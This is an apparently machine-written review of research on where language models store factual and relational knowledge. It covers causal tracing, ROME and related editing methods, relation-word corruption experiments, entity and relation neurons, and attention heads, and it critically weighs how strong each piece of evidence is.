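# Relational knowledge in language models and the assumption that MLP layers store facts

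## How a language model recalls a fact, and why MLP layers were thought to store it

Large language models pick up facts as they learn to predict text. Given "The Space Needle is located in the city of", even an old model such as GPT-2 continues with "Seattle". The model must store this fact somewhere in its weights. These models are made of two kinds of component, attention layers and MLP layers, and since 2022 the usual view has been that the middle MLP layers store facts. *Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2024) examines whether this is also true of the relation in a fact (the "is located in"), and concludes that both attention and MLP layers store relational knowledge.

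### Fact triples and transformer layers

Researchers write a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). The subject and object are called entities. To test whether a model has the fact, they turn s and r into a prompt, here called an entity prompt, and measure the probability the model gives to o as the next word. Most of the early evidence comes from two models that are now old and small, GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) and GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers).

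Both are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds one vector for each token at each layer, the token's hidden state. The hidden state starts as an embedding of the token and its position, and each layer l then adds two things to it:

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

The term a(l) comes from the attention layer, which takes a weighted mixture of information from this token and the tokens before it. The term m(l) comes from the MLP layer, which processes each token position separately. The model makes its prediction from the last token's hidden state at the last layer.

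A token's hidden state can depend on earlier tokens but never on later ones. In "The Space Needle is in downtown", the hidden states at "Needle" would be the same if the text continued "opened in the year" instead. So the MLP layers at that position act before the relation has appeared. The result then has to reach the end of the prompt, and Geva, Bastings and colleagues point out in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) that only attention layers carry information between positions.

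### Causal tracing

The case that MLP layers store facts begins with causal tracing, a method Meng, Bau and colleagues developed in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). It runs the model three times on the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown".

In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save every hidden state. In the noised run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of ordinary embeddings. The model loses much of the information about which building the prompt names, and the probability of "Seattle" drops. The third run starts from the same noisy input, but at one token and one layer the researchers put back the hidden state saved from the clean run, and let the model compute onwards from there. If "Seattle" recovers, that one state carried something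 the answer depends on. The size of the recovery is the indirect effect of the state:

IE = P(Seattle, noised with one state restored) − P(Seattle, noised)

Meng and colleagues averaged this over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. The noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.47%. Restoring a single hidden state at the last subject token ("Needle"), around layer 15, raised it by 8.7 percentage points. They had expected strong effects at the end of the prompt, just before the answer, but those at the end of the subject's name, earlier in the prompt, were new.

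A hidden state mixes the output of both kinds of layer, so Meng and colleagues next restored only MLP outputs or only attention outputs. Restoring one layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored the outputs of ten neighboring layers at a time. The peaks they found therefore belong to a group of layers rather than to any one layer. At the last subject token, the indirect effect peaked at 6.6 points for MLP layers and 1.6 points for attention layers.

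At the last token of the prompt, the order reverses, and attention layers have a larger effect than MLP layers. Restoring ten attention layers around layer 32 raised the probability of the right answer to 16.5%. This gain of about 8 points was larger than the one the MLP layers produced at the subject. Meng and colleagues interpreted this late effect as copying, in which the MLP layers have already retrieved the fact and attention moves it to where the model needs it. That is a reasonable reading, but the results would look much the same if the late attention layers did some of the retrieving.

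The results behind these averages also varied a fair amount. The decisive token was "Windows" in "Windows Media Player" and "Mitsubishi" in "Mitsubishi Electric". The first few attention layers at the last subject token mattered more visibly in GPT-J and the larger GPT-NeoX than in GPT-2 XL, and Meng and colleagues acknowledged that attention weights might play a larger part in storing facts in those two models.

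This experiment adds noise only to the subject. A state that holds only information about the relation is the same in the clean and noised runs, so restoring it changes nothing, however much the answer depends on it. Wei and colleagues' tracing experiment adds noise to the relation words instead.

### Severing

Restoring a hidden state at a low layer also changes everything that later layers compute from it. To find out which of these computations matter, Meng and colleagues repeated the restoration while holding the MLP outputs at that token at their noised values, so the MLP layers could not respond to the restored state. They call this severing the MLP layers. After severing, states in the lowest layers lost their effect on the answer, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. The MLP layers in between therefore turn information about the subject into something the answer needs.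 When the researchers froze the attention layers instead, they saw no such difference between low and high layers.

The test behind this apparent support for MLP layers may not treat MLP and attention layers equally. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) ran restoration and severing on 17 models. GPT and LLaMA models mostly followed the older pattern. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models distilled from Qwen, restoring the early attention layers at the last subject token had a strong effect. But in Qwen-2.5-1.5B, severing the attention layer with the most concentrated effect removed about 8% of the indirect effect, compared with 84% for the corresponding MLP layer.

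Choe and colleagues then set the attention outputs to zero over five consecutive layers, and the share of fitting words among the model's top predictions fell substantially. They argue that information blocked in one attention layer can take another route, whereas an MLP layer's contribution at a token cannot. If they are right, a small effect from severing attention is weak evidence that attention is unimportant.

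### ROME: rewriting a fact in one matrix

Tracing examines activations, the numbers a model computes while it runs, but a claim about storage concerns the model's weights. Meng and colleagues therefore built an editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). They reasoned that if a middle MLP layer holds a fact, changing that layer's weights in the right way should change the fact the model recalls.

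An MLP layer has two matrices. The first turns the hidden state into a pattern of neuron activations, and the second, W, turns that pattern into the output m(l). ROME treats W as a memory in which each activation pattern is a key k, each output is a value v, and a lookup computes Wk = v. Editing the model's stored location for the Space Needle to Paris then takes three steps.

The first step is to find the key. The researchers run the model on short texts that end in "Space Needle", each with a different random beginning, and record the activation pattern at the last subject token in one layer (layer 18 for GPT-2 XL). They average these patterns to get the key k₁.

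The next step is to find the value, a vector v₁ that makes the model answer "Paris" when v₁ replaces the MLP layer's output at the last subject token. Gradient descent searches for this vector with all weights fixed. A penalty term discourages changes in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the Space Needle as a tower after the edit changes its city.

Last, the pair goes into the matrix. ROME looks for a new matrix Ŵ that satisfies Ŵk₁ = v₁ exactly and otherwise disturbs the existing keys K and values V as little as possible, in the sense of least squares. The solution is

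Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k₁)ᵀ, where Λ = (v₁ − Wk₁) / ((C⁻¹k₁)ᵀk₁)

Here C = KKᵀ describes which activation patterns are common, and Meng and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text. The added term is a column vector times a row vector, so it is a matrix of rank one, which gives the method its name. For any other key k, the output shifts by Λ times the number k₁ᵀC⁻¹k, which is near zero for most keys that have little in common with k₁.

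In ROME, the key depends only on the subject. The relation enters only through the prompt that the researchers use when they search for v₁, so the value encodes both the relation and the new object. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) likewise describes the key as encoding the entity and the value as encoding the relation and object. ROME has no separate place for a relation, so it doesn't show whether the model has one.

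### How well the edits worked

For testing, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false facts, each with reworded prompts and with prompts about similar subjects that an edit should leave alone. The success score is the share of cases in which the new object is more probable than the old one after the edit. For the similar subjects the test runs the other way, and the old object should still win. These are the scores for GPT-2 XL, in percent:

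| Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Similar subjects left intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND (a second network proposes the change) | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

ROME is the only method that does well in all three columns. The success score is lenient, though, because the new object only has to be more probable than the old one. The magnitude, the average gap in probability between the two, was 97.9 points on the edited prompt and 62.7 on paraphrases.

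The table is little help in comparing MLP layers with attention layers, because both fine-tuning baselines also changed MLP weights. Meng and colleagues got more relevant evidence by applying ROME at different layers and tokens. Edits worked best at the last subject token and carried over to paraphrases best around layer 18, close to where tracing had found the strongest MLP effect.

Meng and colleagues also tried editing attention weights. They chose layer 33, at the center of the late attention effect, and fine-tuned the query, key and value matrices of all its attention heads, again with a limit on how far each weight could move. After an edit that placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model repeated the new fact when given the prompt used for the edit. But it still described a symbol of France when asked what the Eiffel Tower is, whereas the model edited with ROME called it the symbol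 of Rome. They concluded that late attention layers govern which word comes next, and that the fact is stored elsewhere.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. The comparison changes both the editing algorithm and the location of the edit, and limited fine-tuning also did badly on paraphrases when applied to MLP weights (48.7 in the table). The test also did not include edits to the early attention layers.

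Even a successful ROME edit changes a fact in only one direction. Meng and colleagues report that changing both "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" takes two separate edits.

### The storage hypothesis and its later career

Meng and colleagues based their localized factual association hypothesis on tracing results. They proposed that MLP modules in specific middle layers store factual associations, which the model recalls when it processes the subject's last token. Each of these modules takes in an encoding of the subject and outputs remembered properties of it. The outputs add up over several layers, and attention in the high layers copies the sum to the prompt's last token. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well.

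The follow-up method, MEMIT, relies on the same account but spreads each edit over a range of layers. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) edited layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J to insert 10,000 facts at once, with 96.7% accuracy on the edited prompts. ROME, applied one fact at a time, reached 21.0%.

Geva and colleagues revised the last part of this explanation. They blocked attention between chosen positions in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J and found that information from the relation words reaches the last token before information from the subject does. In their account, early MLP layers add many attributes to the subject's hidden state, and the last token, which already holds the relation, then extracts the attribute that fits. Attention heads usually perform this extraction, and these heads often store links between subjects and attributes in their own weights,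 so on this view attention does more than copy information.

Even so, editing research has largely kept to the 2022 version. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) is about how to make thousands of edits in sequence without wrecking the model. It assumes that MLP layers store facts as keys and values, with the key taken at the last token of the subject.

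In *Moir*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) reran causal tracing on newer models before choosing which MLP layers to edit. Among the instruction-tuned versions, the effect at the last subject token peaked at layer 12 of 32 in OLMo-2 7B, layer 4 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 14 of 36 in Qwen3-8B, so the peak is not always in the middle layers. Because they restored whole hidden states, which contain the output of both attention and MLP layers, their traces show how deep in the network the subject information becomes decisive but not which kind of layer put it there. Choe and colleagues had already cast doubt on whether MLP layers do so in Qwen models.

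## What tracing shows when the relation words are corrupted

Wei and colleagues repeated causal tracing with noise on the relation words instead of the subject. In "The Space Needle is in downtown", the noise would fall on words such as "is in downtown". *Assessing Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Relation Perspective* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2023), a preprint that introduced RaKE, a benchmark for editing relations, had already described the experiment.

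### The experiment and its two descriptions

The researchers traced 1,207 factual statements from Meng and colleagues' collection, using the same noise strength as in the subject traces. They restored whole hidden states, MLP outputs and attention outputs separately, and averaged the indirect effects.

Restoring late layers at the last token of the prompt brought the answer back, as it does when the subject is corrupted. Restoring early layers at the relation words also brought it back. The middle attention layers at the last relation token had a strong effect too, which surprised the researchers.

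The preprint then tests the MLP and attention layers separately by freezing each kind at its noised values at that token. Freezing the MLP layers weakened the effect of restoring states in the early and middle layers, which matches the subject traces. Freezing the attention layers also made a clear difference in layers 10 to 20, where Meng and colleagues had seen none at the last subject token. The preprint concludes from this contrast that the attention parameters in those layers help to store relations.

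The strength of these results is hard to check because both versions show the effects only as plots, without numbers, and neither reports how far the noise lowered the probability of the right answer. It is also unclear which model the 2024 plots show. The preprint's captions mention only GPT-2 XL, but the 2024 captions don't mention a model, and the 2024 paper uses both GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Layers 10 to 20 are in the lower half of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers, yet the 2024 text refers to "mid-to-upper attention layers". That description would fit GPT-J, which has 28 layers, but the paper does not say that the trace comes from GPT-J. The description of the MLP layers also changes, from early and middle layers in the preprint to "higher" ones in 2024.

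The preprint writes the predicted quantity as the probability of r, the relation, while the 2024 paper writes it as the probability of y, the model's prediction. The prompts almost certainly asked for the object, because a relation prompt such as "The relation between Lyon and Beirut is" has no relation words to add noise to. The sample size also supports this reading, since Geva and colleagues followed the same collection procedure for GPT-2 XL and got 1,209 prompts, all asking for the object. If so, the trace measures how the relation words help the model find an object. It doesn't test whether the model can name a relation, which is what the relation edits in the same paper try to change.

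### What noise on the relation words can detect

Some of the effects are close to automatic. Restoring the last token's state in the last layer must restore the answer completely, as Meng and colleagues noted of their own traces. Restoring a relation word in the lowest layer removes the noise from that word, which would recreate the clean run if the relation were a single token. The early effect at the relation words, which Wei and colleagues call non-trivial, mostly confirms that the noise disrupted the model's answer.

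The order of the words creates a larger problem. Suppose that the subject ends at token i and that every relation word comes after it. The noise then changes only embeddings at later positions, which the hidden states at token i cannot draw on. At every layer l,

h(l) at token i, noised run = h(l) at token i, clean run

so restoring the state replaces a vector with an identical vector, and

IE = P(o, noised with this state restored) − P(o, noised) = 0

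The effect is exactly zero for whole hidden states, MLP outputs and attention outputs, and it would be zero even if the MLP layers at the subject held the entire fact. This is an inference from how transformers work, and Wei and colleagues do not discuss it. Their trace therefore can't be evidence against the view that MLP layers store facts at the last subject token. Part of the change in location that they report results from which words they corrupted.

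Some prompts put relation words before the subject, as in "The mother tongue language of Isabelle Breitman is". In these prompts, the noise reaches the subject's states, so the effect there can differ from zero. An average over prompts of both kinds should therefore show a small effect at the subject.

Corrupting the subject instead avoids this limitation, because noise on an early subject spreads to every later token, including the relation words. The two traces are therefore asymmetric, and a difference between their maps does not by itself show a difference between two kinds of knowledge.

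Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that restoring activations finds only the components that process what differs between the two inputs. Swapping the Colosseum for the Louvre therefore finds the parts that handle the landmark, while swapping "in the city of" for "in the country of" finds the parts that determine which of the landmark's attributes the model recalls. Adding noise to the relation words is a cruder version of the second swap.

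Wei and colleagues used only noise, and its crudeness may have affected their results. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared noise with word replacement on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL. They corrupted the subject and restored MLP layers at its last token. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, two to five times as high as with replacement, where it nearly disappeared. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states that never occur on real text, though they don't claim that the results from noise are illusory.

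The last relation token is also the last corrupted token, and it might stand out for that reason alone. Meng and colleagues had checked for this in their subject traces by also adding noise to the word after the subject. The peak stayed at the last subject token, though it was somewhat smaller. No similar check is reported for either version of the relation trace.

### Routing and storage

If the effect of the middle attention layers is real, it could have two explanations. The layers may be routing information that other layers have already produced. Or they may store information themselves, with their weight matrices adding something that was not in the states they read.

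A relation usually takes several words, and the noise damages all of them. Restoring the clean attention output at the last relation token brings in undamaged information about the earlier ones. It may even bring in the answer, because in the clean run the model could already have used the relation at that token to pick the right attribute from the subject. We would therefore expect a large effect even if the attention weights stored nothing about relations.

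Severing doesn't settle whether attention layers store relational knowledge either, because freezing an attention layer also stops it from bringing in information from other tokens. Choe and colleagues argue that severing understates the role of attention. If they are right, the gap in layers 10 to 20 is more believable as a sign that attention matters, but it still doesn't show that attention stores the knowledge. The gap also doesn't contradict Meng and colleagues, who severed attention at the last subject token, because the last relation token has more information to collect from the subject and the other relation words.

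Showing that a component stores facts requires examining its weights. Geva and colleagues did this for individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. They used each head's matrices to compute which output words it would promote for each token of the subject, then checked whether the right attribute was among the top ten. In GPT-2 XL, attention produced the right attribute as its top word for 68.2% of prompts. In 30.2% of these extraction events, the weights of some head contained the link from subject to attribute. So attention weights probably do store some facts. But these heads are mostly in layers 24 to 45, above the layers that Wei and colleagues point to, and they link subjects to attributes, which is different from storing a relation.

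Newer work on timing fits the routing explanation. In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) tested two Llama 3 models, Qwen2.5-3B and Phi-2 by moving states between prompts instead of adding noise. The first test copies the last token's state at one layer from a prompt about the language of France into a prompt about the capital of France. If the model answers "French", the relation determines the answer at that layer. The second test keeps the relation but swaps France for Japan, and it succeeds if the model answers "Tokyo".

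The relation began to determine the answer 10 to 16 layers before the entity did, with the start defined as the point where more than 40% of swaps succeeded at two tested layers in a row. At the best layer, a state taken from a prompt about the language of Japan and placed in a prompt about France made the model answer "French" in 79 to 86% of cases and "Japanese" in at most 11%. At that depth, the last token evidently encodes the relation largely independently of any particular entity.

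The relation came to determine the models' predictions between 21% and 44% of the way through these models. Layers 10 to 20 of GPT-2 XL span almost the same range, 21% to 42%. This overlap would be expected if attention in those layers moved the relation to the position where the model makes its prediction, but it is only suggestive because the models differ. Agarwal swapped whole hidden states, so those results don't show which kind of layer was responsible.

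Agarwal also swapped the state at the entity's own token, which changed the answer in 90 to 100% of cases in early layers. Agarwal describes the entity's late arrival as "delayed routing, not delayed knowledge", which goes a little too far. In the lowest layers, this swap is nearly the same as typing "Japan" in place of "France". It shows that information about which country the prompt names is present early, but the model may still have to retrieve the capital.

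Just before the model produces the object, both attention and MLP layers contain readable information about the relation. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, trained linear classifiers to pick the right relation out of five in Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. Classifiers using the contributions of single attention heads were right 89.7 to 91.1% of the time. When the researchers passed the same contributions into the MLP layers, accuracy was 88.4 to 90.9%. These scores are not evidence about where the information is stored, because a classifier can read information passing through a layer as easily as information that originates there.

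### The same trace with numbers

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) reported a very similar trace in more detail in *Relation Also Knows*. They added noise to the relation words in 1,000 prompts and measured the probability of the object, which removes the doubt about what the model was predicting. In GPT-2 XL, the indirect effect averaged over layers was 2.23% at the last relation token and at most 0.06% at every other position. At the last subject token it was 0.04%, close to the zero that the word order implies. In GPT-J, the effect at the last relation token was 3.15%. The pattern was faint in Llama-2 7B, with an effect of 0.06% at the last relation token and 0.01 to 0.02% elsewhere.

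Both MLP and attention layers had their largest effects at the last relation token, which agrees with Wei and colleagues. But Liu and colleagues mention that this is also the last token of the prompt. Everything the model uses for its prediction has to pass through that position, so a peak there doesn't show whether the model works out the relation there or only gives its answer there. In the prompt about Isabelle Breitman's mother tongue, this token is the word "is", which has very little to do with languages, so attention must have brought the relation there.

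To compare MLP and attention layers, Liu and colleagues adapted the attributes rate, a measure from Geva and colleagues. For each relation, they collected 200 possible objects from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The list for "is a native speaker of" includes French, Esperanto and Urdu. At each layer, they converted the hidden state at the last relation token into a ranking of output words, as if the model had to predict from that layer, and counted how many of the top 50 were on the list. The rate rose from the first layer to about layer 36 of GPT-2 XL and then leveled off. Blocking the MLP layers at this token lowered the final rate far more than blocking the attention layers.

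They conclude that MLP layers are mainly responsible for gathering relational knowledge. Their result is the best evidence in any of these traces that MLP and attention layers differ, and it favors MLP layers. However, a high rate shows that the model represents languages in general, but it doesn't show whether the model can match people to the languages they speak. Blocking MLP layers may also damage the hidden state as a whole. And the measure would miss relation information that doesn't take the form of likely answers, including any that attention passes to the MLP layers for processing.

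### Editing at the last relation token

Liu and colleagues used this result to design RETS, an editing method meant to avoid a fault in ROME, which tends to change other facts about the same subject. After a ROME edit changed Lionel Messi's native language to Chinese in GPT-2 XL, the model also gave his club as Shanghai Shenhua. ROME's edit acts at the subject, before the model processes the relation words in the prompt.

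RETS makes the same kind of rank-one change to an MLP matrix, but in layer 36 and with a key taken at the last relation token. At that point the state contains the relation but only a little information about the subject. Keys for prompts with the same relation and different subjects have an average cosine similarity of 0.54, so an edit meant for Messi can spread to other people. To limit this, RETS collects keys Kᵣ from 20,000 other factual prompts and looks for a matrix that also preserves their outputs. In the ROME formula, this replaces C with C + KᵣKᵣᵀ.

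These are the success scores on 10,000 CounterFact edits of GPT-2 XL, in percent. The last column gives the share of cases in which an unrelated fact about the subject survives:

| Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Similar subjects left intact | Other facts about the subject left intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 76.0 | 41.1 |
| RETS | 100.0 | 71.5 | 68.6 | 78.5 |
| RETS without the subject constraint | 100.0 | 67.2 | 35.1 | 86.9 |

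RETS protects the subject's other facts much better but works less well on paraphrases. The keys for paraphrases of the same fact have an average similarity of only 0.39, lower than for prompts about different subjects, so the edit often doesn't take effect when a question is reworded. The constraint also makes the model's writing less fluent. The fluency score is 622.6 with ROME, 577.4 with RETS, and 626.1 with RETS without the constraint.

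The edits confirm that the last relation token is a good place to make a change that depends on the relation. They are poor evidence that the fact is stored there, because ROME changes the same facts at another token, 18 layers lower, and both methods succeed on every edited prompt. Liu and colleagues also edited only MLP weights, and acknowledge that they left out other components.

### An edit in the fifth MLP layer

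Li, Chen and Wang (2024) report a different location in *Trace and Edit Relation Associations in GPT*. Their traces showed MLP effects at the beginning and end of the prompt and attention effects at its last token, and they chose to edit relations in the fifth MLP layer.

Their prompts make this hard to accept as a finding about stored knowledge. A typical prompt includes a sentence saying that Manchester has a large regional airport, and asks for the relation between the airport and Manchester in that sentence. A model can answer by reading the sentence, without recalling anything about Manchester. The method also has to take its key from a subject, and the researchers used the word "relation" as the subject for every item. The edit therefore attaches a new answer to that word, whichever two entities the prompt is about.

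The scores give no reason to prefer layer 5. On 560 items, paraphrase success was 41.07% after edits in layer 5 and 40.71% after edits in layer 17, the layer used for ordinary ROME. With one paraphrase per item, that is 230 successes against 228, and the unedited model already had 220. Both edits worked almost perfectly on the original wording but failed to carry over to the paraphrases. The published example suggests why, since its paraphrase uses "relationship" instead of the word the edit depends on.

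## Neurons and attention heads that carry entity or relation information

Causal tracing restores whole hidden states or layer outputs, thousands of numbers at a time. Other studies identify individual MLP neurons and attention heads that respond to one entity or one relation. Most then switch them off to see what the model can no longer do.

### Entity cells

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for "entity cells", MLP neurons that respond to one entity whatever the prompt asks about it. They took 200 popular entities from PopQA, a collection of factual questions, and put each one into prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". At the last token of the name they recorded the activation of every MLP neuron, and standardized it using the neuron's activations on 399 generic prompts. Each neuron then got a score:

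S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

Here z is the standardized activation, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the prompts about one entity. The score is high if the neuron responds strongly and about equally to all of these prompts. The neuron with the highest score became the entity's candidate cell. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, 99% of the candidates were in layers 0 to 5, earlier than the middle layers where Meng and colleagues located facts.

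To test each candidate neuron, Yona and colleagues multiplied its activation by a factor that they lowered from 1 to −3. With the Obama neuron at −3, the model's recall score for Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while its score for Trump fell only to 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 had an entity-specific effect of this kind. Yona and colleagues call this causal necessity, but a factor of −3 subtracts three times what the neuron normally adds, rather than just removing it. That could damage the model's representation of Obama even if the model could have managed without the neuron.

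In the opposite test, which is more impressive, the researchers replaced the name with X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", gave X the average hidden state of an entity, and then activated one entity's cell. They used 109 questions that the model got right with the real name, and counted a success if the first token of the right answer was among the model's top five. Activating the matching cell worked in 63.3% of cases, compared with 1.8% both for another entity's cell and for the average state alone. The 63.3% is probably somewhat too high, because they tried nine activation strengths for each entity and kept the best.

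A single neuron can therefore be enough to specify which entity a question is about. The spouse's name must still come from elsewhere in the model, so this is much stronger evidence about how the model identifies entities than about where it stores facts.

It is also uncertain whether every cell represents an entity. One neuron ranked first for "Paris" in several scripts, and another for most misspellings of "Barack Obama", which suggests that these neurons respond to more than a string of letters. But the published list also assigns one neuron to both Madrid and Atlético de Madrid, and another to both Troy and Helen of Troy. The method uses only the last token of a name, so some cells may respond to a word that several entities share.

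The results are much weaker outside the Qwen2.5 models:

| Model | Cells that pass the ablation test (of 200) | Of these, cells that pass the injection test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

The study ranked only MLP neurons, so it can't show whether attention heads also identify entities. This matters particularly for Qwen, where Choe and colleagues found strong effects from early attention layers at the last subject token.

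### Relation neurons in MLP layers

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons that respond to a relation regardless of the entity. They studied 12 relations, such as a company's CEO or a star's constellation, in Llama-2 7B and 13B.

The researchers treated each neuron as a classifier for a given relation. For every prompt, they averaged the neuron's output over all tokens and used the result as a score for whether the prompt was about the relation. The positive examples were prompts about the relation that the model answered correctly, and there were four times as many negative examples from other relations. Average precision measures how well the score separates the two groups, with 1 meaning every positive example ranks above every negative one. The researchers kept the 3,000 best neurons for each relation, about 0.4%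 of the MLP neurons in the 7B model. Most were in the middle layers.

They then set the output of these neurons to zero and tested the model on 50 new facts per relation. Accuracy fell for most relations in both models, and in the 13B model it fell to zero for the countries of landmarks. Switching off 3,000 random neurons made little difference. Some relations depend on very few neurons. In the 7B model, switching off only 50 lowered accuracy on constellations from 80% to 50%. Accuracy on people's occupations, however, was still about 20% with 50,000 neurons off.

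Liu and colleagues argue that only the relation can explain these drops, because the test facts share no entities with the facts used to select the neurons. But their split only guarantees that the subjects are different. One of the relations links more than 300 landmarks to their continents, so the same few continents must appear as objects in both sets. Neurons that promote continent names would therefore pass this test too. The blocking test in *Relation Also Knows*, by a different Liu and colleagues, has the same ambiguity.

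The neurons seem to respond to more than the wording of the prompts. Switching them off still lowered accuracy in most cases after the researchers translated the test prompts into five other languages.

The neurons can also compensate for one another. Across the 12 relations, the 7B model answered 103 test prompts correctly with 1,000 neurons switched off but wrongly with 3,000 switched off. Switching off just the additional 2,000 made it fail on only 25 of these prompts. So MLP layers do contain relation neurons, but for most facts no small group of them is decisive.

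The main experiments leave out attention because the researchers accepted from earlier work that knowledge is mostly stored in MLP layers, so these experiments can't support that assumption. In an appendix, the researchers selected 3,000 neurons from the attention matrices of the 7B model and found that accuracy dropped for some relations and hardly changed for others. They explain this by saying that attention is shared across relations and that facts are mainly stored in MLP layers. But they got similar results when they selected neurons only from the MLP layers' output matrices, which ROME edits. If such a weak effect ruled out attention as a place where facts are stored, it would also rule out the matrices ROME edits.

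### Attention heads that hold or read relations

The best evidence for relational knowledge in attention comes from the weights themselves. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, extended the kind of weight analysis that Geva and colleagues had done to 20 relations and six models. A head transforms whatever it reads with two matrices, which can be multiplied into one, W_VO. Combining this with the model's embedding matrix E and its output matrix U gives

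M = E · W_VO · U

M is a table with a score for every pair of tokens, showing how strongly the head promotes the second token when it reads the first. If "Paris" is among the ten highest scores for "France", the head links that country to its capital. A head counts as implementing the relation if this works for at least 15% of the known pairs. (For the Llama models, with their larger vocabulary, the researchers used the top 25.)

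To check that the model uses these heads, they set the outputs of the highest-scoring ones to zero, up to 150 heads in Pythia 12B. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

| Relation | Before | Relation's heads removed | Random heads removed | Other relations, before and after removing the same heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 97 | 0 | 95 | 89, 90 |
| Country to language | 100 | 8 | 96 | 89, 89 |
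| Object to superclass | 78 | 39 | 68 | 90, 87 |
| Adjective to comparative | 91 | 20 | 82 | 92, 63 |

For countries, the damage was almost entirely limited to the relation in question. The drops were often smaller in Llama-3.1 models, but for 9 of 11 relations they were still larger than in both comparisons.

This is much stronger evidence than a trace, because the pairs can be read from the heads' weights and the model fails without those heads. But the heads may not be the only source of the capital. In a real prompt, MLP layers may already have added it to the hidden state that a head reads, and removing the head would also cut off that information. The method is also limited to pairs of single tokens and works less well in early layers.

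Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, describe "relation heads", which carry information about a relation but not about any entity. These heads act at the end of the prompt and read mainly from the relation words. They promote many possible answers of the right kind, and the subject barely affects which ones. A head counts as a relation head only if the relation words contribute more than ten times as much as the subject to its effect on the answer. The answers may be stored in the heads' own weights, or MLP layers may have added them to the states at the relation words.

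The relation also affects which heads attend to the subject. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, used prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Changing the relation altered which heads attended to the last subject token far more than changing the year did. The researchers then removed only the information carried from the subject by the 10% of heads most sensitive to the relation. This hurt correct predictions, so the model relies on this selection of heads.

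Popovič and Färber, whose classifiers could read the relation from both kinds of layer, also traced what a head contributes back to individual tokens. For head h, the contribution from token j to the position t just before the object is

Δ_h(t, j) = W_O,h · A_h(t, j) · V_h(j)

where A_h is the attention weight, V_h is the value vector the head reads at token j, and W_O,h is the head's output matrix. Adding this up over all tokens gives the head's full contribution. With only the part from the subject's last token, the classifiers picked the right relation out of five about 65% of the time, compared with about 90% for the full contribution. Much of the readable information about the relation therefore comes from other words.

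The classifiers did worse when they had to choose among 16 relations. Their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 67 to 72%. In Llama-3.1-8B, scores for individual relations ranged from 40% for "part of" to 99% for "constellation". Popovič and Färber point out that their method explains the classifier's decisions, not the language model's. Their prompts also contain the whole sentence with the names blanked out, so the model can read the relation from the text.

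### Paraphrases and the neurons they use

If a fact is stored in particular neurons, different wordings of a question about it should use the same ones. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, who share authors with Wei and colleagues, tested this in GPT-2, Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B. For each wording they located "knowledge neurons", the MLP neurons that contribute most to the answer according to a localization method. They then calculated a consistency score for each fact:

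CS = (neurons found for at least two wordings) / (neurons found for any wording)

In GPT-2, 42% of facts scored below a fixed threshold with all three localization methods. The share was 55% in Llama-2 7B and 77% in Llama-3 8B. These shares depend on the threshold, but even the facts that passed had an average score of only 0.16 to 0.25.

Erasing facts led to the same problem. In Llama-3 8B, the researchers set the weights of the neurons for one wording to zero. The score for how well the erasure carried over to other wordings was 0.04 for inconsistent facts and 0.30 for consistent ones. Erasing the neurons for all wordings raised the score for inconsistent facts to 0.40 but also raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, by 105%. Paraphrases keep the subject and change how the relation is expressed, so the instability probably has more to do with the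 relation than with the entity.

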